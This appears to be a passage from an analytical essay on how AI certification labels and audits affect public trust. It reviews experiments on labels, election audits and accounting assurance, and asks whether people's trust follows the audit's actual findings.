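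The increase in affective trust is odd. One statement participants rated was "MyJob cares about my well-being". An audit can establish that a hiring tool keeps logs or treats groups alike, but if a label makes people more willing to agree that the tool cares about them, they are drawing a conclusion that no audit could support.

Cognitive trust was 0.55 points higher with the detailed label than with the simple one, and affective trust was 0.41 points higher. De Almeida and colleagues take this as a reason to put more information on labels. However, both labels described the same imaginary certification, and the longer one added a list of principles but no evidence that the system met them. The experiment can't show whether readers found the list informative or merely impressive.

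The third experiment also compared high stakes (job and university applications) with low stakes (recommendations for music and television series), and found no significant difference in the label's effect. This conflicts with the Swiss finding by Scharowski and colleagues that labels matter more when the stakes are high. The newer result is more reliable because the researchers assigned the stakes at random, while the Swiss participants picked their own examples. Scharowski and colleagues also tested the label's effect separately for high and low stakes, and did not report a test of the difference between the two. But the newer result is still consistent with a moderate difference of about a third of a point in either direction.

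### What a label does to systems without one

In the third experiment, participants rated a second system, which had no label, after rating the first. Those who had seen a label on the first system gave the second 3.92 for cognitive trust, compared with 4.21 among those who had seen no label. Their intention to use it was also lower, at 3.03 compared with 3.32. The drop in affective trust was smaller and could be due to chance.

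The loss of about 0.3 points is more than a third of what the label added to cognitive trust in the certified system. de Almeida and colleagues point out that this could give certified companies a competitive advantage, which would be unfair if certification were slow or biased.

Whether people are right to trust an unlabelled system less depends on how many sound systems have labels. Suppose 70% of systems are sound, and 5% of the unsound ones get a label by mistake. If only 30% of the sound systems have labels, a missing label should lower a reader's estimate that a system is sound from 70% to about 63%. If 90% of them have labels, it should lower the estimate to about 20%. The volunteers knew none of these figures, so we can't say whether their reaction was too strong or too weak. In a new voluntary scheme, though, few systems will have labels at first, and many unlabelled ones will belong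 to companies that haven't applied yet.

### Whether trust follows the verdict

Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that when a label only marks systems that passed an audit, a missing label could mean that the system failed or that nobody audited it. A graded label can show a bad result. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) showed 102 people, with an average age of 27, two imaginary products, a smart fridge and a voice assistant. They rated each product without a label, and then with labels showing a low, intermediate or high level of data security and privacy.

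Trust rose and anxiety fell as the level shown increased. The data are more than 10⁴⁴ times more likely if the level affects trust than if it doesn't. This ratio is overwhelming evidence that the effect exists, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is. The ratio is also so high partly because each person saw all three levels, which made the difference hard to miss.

Participants trusted unlabelled products about as much as products with the intermediate label. So a low label would make people more cautious than no label, which an ordinary pass-only certificate cannot do. Companies with poor security therefore have a reason to avoid a voluntary label, because people would trust their products more without one.

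Text labels produced more trust and less anxiety than graphical labels with the same information, but people would pay a larger premium for better security when the labels were graphical. Pfeuffer suggests that text is better for raising trust and that graphics may appeal more to companies. But if the aim is calibrated trust, a format that raises trust at the same security level is not obviously better.

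This experiment comes closer than the others to measuring calibration, because people responded to bad news as well as good. But their ratings followed the label, and because the product was imaginary, the label was correct by definition. People who follow the label on a real product could be misled, as they could be by the privacy seals, which appeared on websites that were worse than average.

In a later doctoral dissertation, Scharowski presented certification labels as a way to increase users' "warranted trust". The Swiss survey could not test whether the trust its label added was warranted. Participants' average trust in high-stakes systems rose from 49 to 58 after they saw the label, but that increase is too large if the auditors pass nearly every system and too small if they are strict.

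*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change participants' trust in an AI system. Trust rose only among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal, which suggests that some people consider who issued a label. Of the kinds of information about AI systems that participants considered, they understood verification seals the least but wanted verification the most.

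This may conflict less with the other findings than it seems. In their third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues told people that a specialised foundation had awarded the label, that a panel of experts had checked the system, and that the criteria came from the European Commission's expert group. That is close to recommending the issuer. A seal on a website would usually come with much less explanation. If the explanation causes most of the effect, real labels will have smaller effects than those in the experiments, at least until people know and trust the organisations behind them.

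### Who people want as the auditor

When Scharowski and colleagues asked their 302 participants who should award the label, 49% named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company. Blösser and Weihrauch, in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, ran an online experiment covering four kinds of AI decision. People similarly seemed to approve most of government certification, and preferred non-profit certifiers to for-profit ones. In a 2026 survey experiment with 3,002 people, respondents rewarded firms for having audits but valued a company's audit of itself less than an external one.

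Many existing AI audits don't fit these preferences. The Netherlands Court of Audit fits them well, but private firms chosen by the audited company or its vendor carried out most of the audits of online platforms and hiring tools. These firms' independence rules may be sound, but most people have no way of knowing that.

RAND's 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, also found very strong support for monitoring and oversight of the most powerful AI systems. In Verasight's 2026 poll, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 30% trusted the US government more than the developer, Anthropic, to determine whether a model was safe, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% did not feel familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. In the same poll, 43% thought the regulations that AI companies had proposed for themselves were designed mainly to benefit the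 companies, and 9% thought they were designed mainly to protect the public.

A large share of respondents had no opinion, which is a reason to be cautious about the other results. Most respondents have probably never seen an AI audit, so they are choosing between types of institution they know from other settings. Their support for oversight also doesn't show that a particular audit would change their minds, only that they want oversight.

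### Evidence from election audits

Elections offer a better test of how people react to the contents of an audit. Many US states check a sample of ballots after an election, and these checks routinely find small errors. In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,000 Americans about imaginary audits, varying their findings and methods.

In the first experiment, all participants read that a Democrat had won a presidential election. One group learned nothing more, and a second read that an audit had confirmed the result. The other two groups also read that the audited count differed from the original, by 0.02% in one group and 1% in the other. Participants then said how confident they were that the right candidate had won, that the election was accurate and secure, and that officials had counted the votes as voters intended.

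In the experiment by Jaffe and colleagues, simply mentioning an audit made no measurable difference, although an earlier experiment by Traugott and Conrad found that it increased trust. Giving a figure for the errors slightly raised confidence that the right candidate had won, but did not significantly change the answers to the other two questions. This positive result is weak. Jaffe and colleagues made nine comparisons, and if none of the treatments had any effect, at least two of nine independent comparisons would reach the usual 5% threshold about 7% of the time. The information also accounted for less than 1% of the variation in people's confidence.

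People also reacted almost identically to the two error rates, though one was 50 times the other. That makes sense for beliefs about who won, because both audits confirmed the winner. But a 1% discrepancy is much weaker evidence that officials counted the votes correctly, yet the estimated effects were 0.028 for the smaller error and 0.029 for the larger one.

In a second experiment, participants compared two imaginary counties at a time and chose the one whose election result they trusted more. The descriptions varied in six ways, including how many ballots the audit covered, how many errors it found, who conducted it and whether the public could see the results.

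People favoured counties that posted their audit results publicly, and keeping them private counted against a county more than any other feature. People also preferred audits of 10% of the ballots to audits of 1%, and audits by outside contractors to audits by state or local officials. The number of errors found had no consistent effect. Counties whose audits found ten wrong ballots did slightly better than average, while those with none or 100 did about average.

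Jaffe and colleagues conclude that how officials conduct an audit matters much more to voters than what it finds, unless it uncovers exceptionally large errors. This is reassuring for honest auditors, because officials can publish small mistakes without destroying confidence, and the features voters reward (openness, a larger sample and outside involvement) mostly make an audit better. Judging an election this way is also reasonable, since a few miscounted votes rarely change the winner.

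Worryingly, an auditor can supply these features without finding out much. An outside firm could check many harmless things, publish everything, and get more credit than a small team that found a serious fault. The risk is greater for AI audits than for election audits, because AI audits rarely have a simple outcome to confirm. If an auditor reports that a company's monitoring misses 1% of dangerous actions, readers need to know how many such actions there are and how bad one could be. Readers who credit the audit mainly for being public and independent may assume the 1% is as harmless as a few miscounted ballots.

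That people prefer outside contractors for election audits seems to contradict the AI surveys, where they prefer government. This is probably because state and local governments run elections, so an official who audits one is checking the government's own work. In both settings, people seem to prefer an auditor who is separate from the organisation under audit.

However, people can disagree along political lines about who counts as separate. Republicans and independents strongly preferred outside contractors, while Democrats trusted them less. Jaffe and colleagues connect this to the 2020 election, after which Republican politicians in Arizona and Wisconsin hired outsiders whose reviews quickly became partisan disputes. An AI auditor with ties to one side of the debate over regulation could meet the same reaction, however good its work is.

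### Do audits raise credibility in other industries?

Brundage and colleagues argue that audits raise credibility across industries, but the four works they cite are too narrow a basis for that claim. In *The Audit Society*, Power supports the idea that audits reassure people but treats this as a problem. *Fear and risk in the audit process* is about the work of auditing, not the public's reaction to it. The other two are about how investors respond to assurance of sustainability figures and how they view internal and external auditors. Investors have money at stake, and they may read an audit opinion more carefully than someone choosing a chatbot.

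Other accounting experiments support a limited version of the claim. In *Does level of CPA firm assurance affect investing decisions?* (2019), people saw an investment as less risky as the accountant's involvement increased from none to a "compilation", then a review, then a full audit. Well-calibrated readers should respond in broadly this way, except to a compilation, in which the accountant arranges the company's own figures in the standard format and gives no assurance that they are right. If a compilation reassured readers, they were responding to the accountant's involvement rather than to any checking.

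*Managing Expectations* (2025) compared how MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors, and experienced auditors responded to sustainability information with either limited or reasonable assurance. The students could tell the two levels apart, but they adjusted their confidence too little compared with the auditors. This is the most direct measurement of calibration in any of these experiments because it has a benchmark outside the readers' own opinions, although auditors may think too highly of auditing. Readers may make the same mistake with the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI companies, understanding that Level 1 is weaker than Level 3 but still giving Level 1 too much weight.

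Investors also respond to unwelcome information. US auditors must disclose "critical audit matters", the parts of an audit that required especially difficult judgement. *The Effects of Disclosing Critical Audit Matters and Auditor Tenure* reports that participants were less willing to invest when the auditor disclosed such a matter than when the auditor said there were none. Those who saw such a disclosure also perceived a greater risk of errors in the accounts and found the management's disclosures less credible. How long the auditor had worked for the company had no significant effect on willingness to invest, even though participants noticed and understood this information.

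Auditors report critical audit matters, the hardest parts of an audit to judge, even when the company's accounts are entirely correct. An AI auditor who honestly described the hardest parts of an assessment might therefore lower readers' trust in a sound system. If companies expect that reaction, they will prefer auditors who describe fewer difficulties.

### From one label to years of reports

The experiments with the most complete published results measured the following:

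| Study | Trust | Calibration | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scharowski and colleagues | Ratings before and after a label | Not tested, since every label meant a pass | Stated willingness to use |
| de Almeida and colleagues | Ratings with and without a label | Not tested, though they measured the effect on unlabelled systems | Stated intention to use |
| Pfeuffer | Ratings at three label levels | Partly, since trust followed the level shown | Stated willingness to pay |
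| Jaffe and colleagues | Confidence in election results | Partly, since they varied the errors found | Choice between imaginary counties |

None of the three AI studies in the table observed people using a real system or followed participants over time, and all three had people read a label rather than an audit report. de Almeida and colleagues note that their label was new to participants and that its effect could change with familiarity. The effect might grow as people learn to recognise the label, or fade as they stop noticing it. Interviewees in the Swiss study feared that too many competing labels would confuse people, which they said had happened with organic food.

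Real audit reports are also far more complicated than a label. Nearly all of the EU's first platform audits ended in a negative overall opinion. Someone who read one of them might lose trust in that platform, but after reading them all, they might conclude that every platform is equally bad or that a negative opinion means very little. Apollo and OpenAI disagreed publicly about access before Apollo had published any findings. Experiments with a single favourable label don't show how people would react to either situation.

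The Swiss label lasts three years, but a company may replace its AI model several times in that period. Unless someone audits each new version, people could go on trusting a label that describes a system the company no longer uses. The Swiss survey lasted only 15 minutes, so it cannot show whether people would notice.

A field experiment could answer some of these questions. A job website could randomly show some visitors a clear summary of an employer's bias audit and count how many in each group apply. If about 10% normally apply, the website would need roughly 14,700 visitors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point change, which is feasible for a large site. The experiment would also have to include employers with good and bad audit results. If the summary attracted as many extra applicants to an employer with an impact ratio of 0.60 as to one with a ratio of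 0.95, the applicants would be responding to the existence of an audit rather than its findings. Employers with poor results have little reason to volunteer for such a test, so a regulator might have to arrange it.
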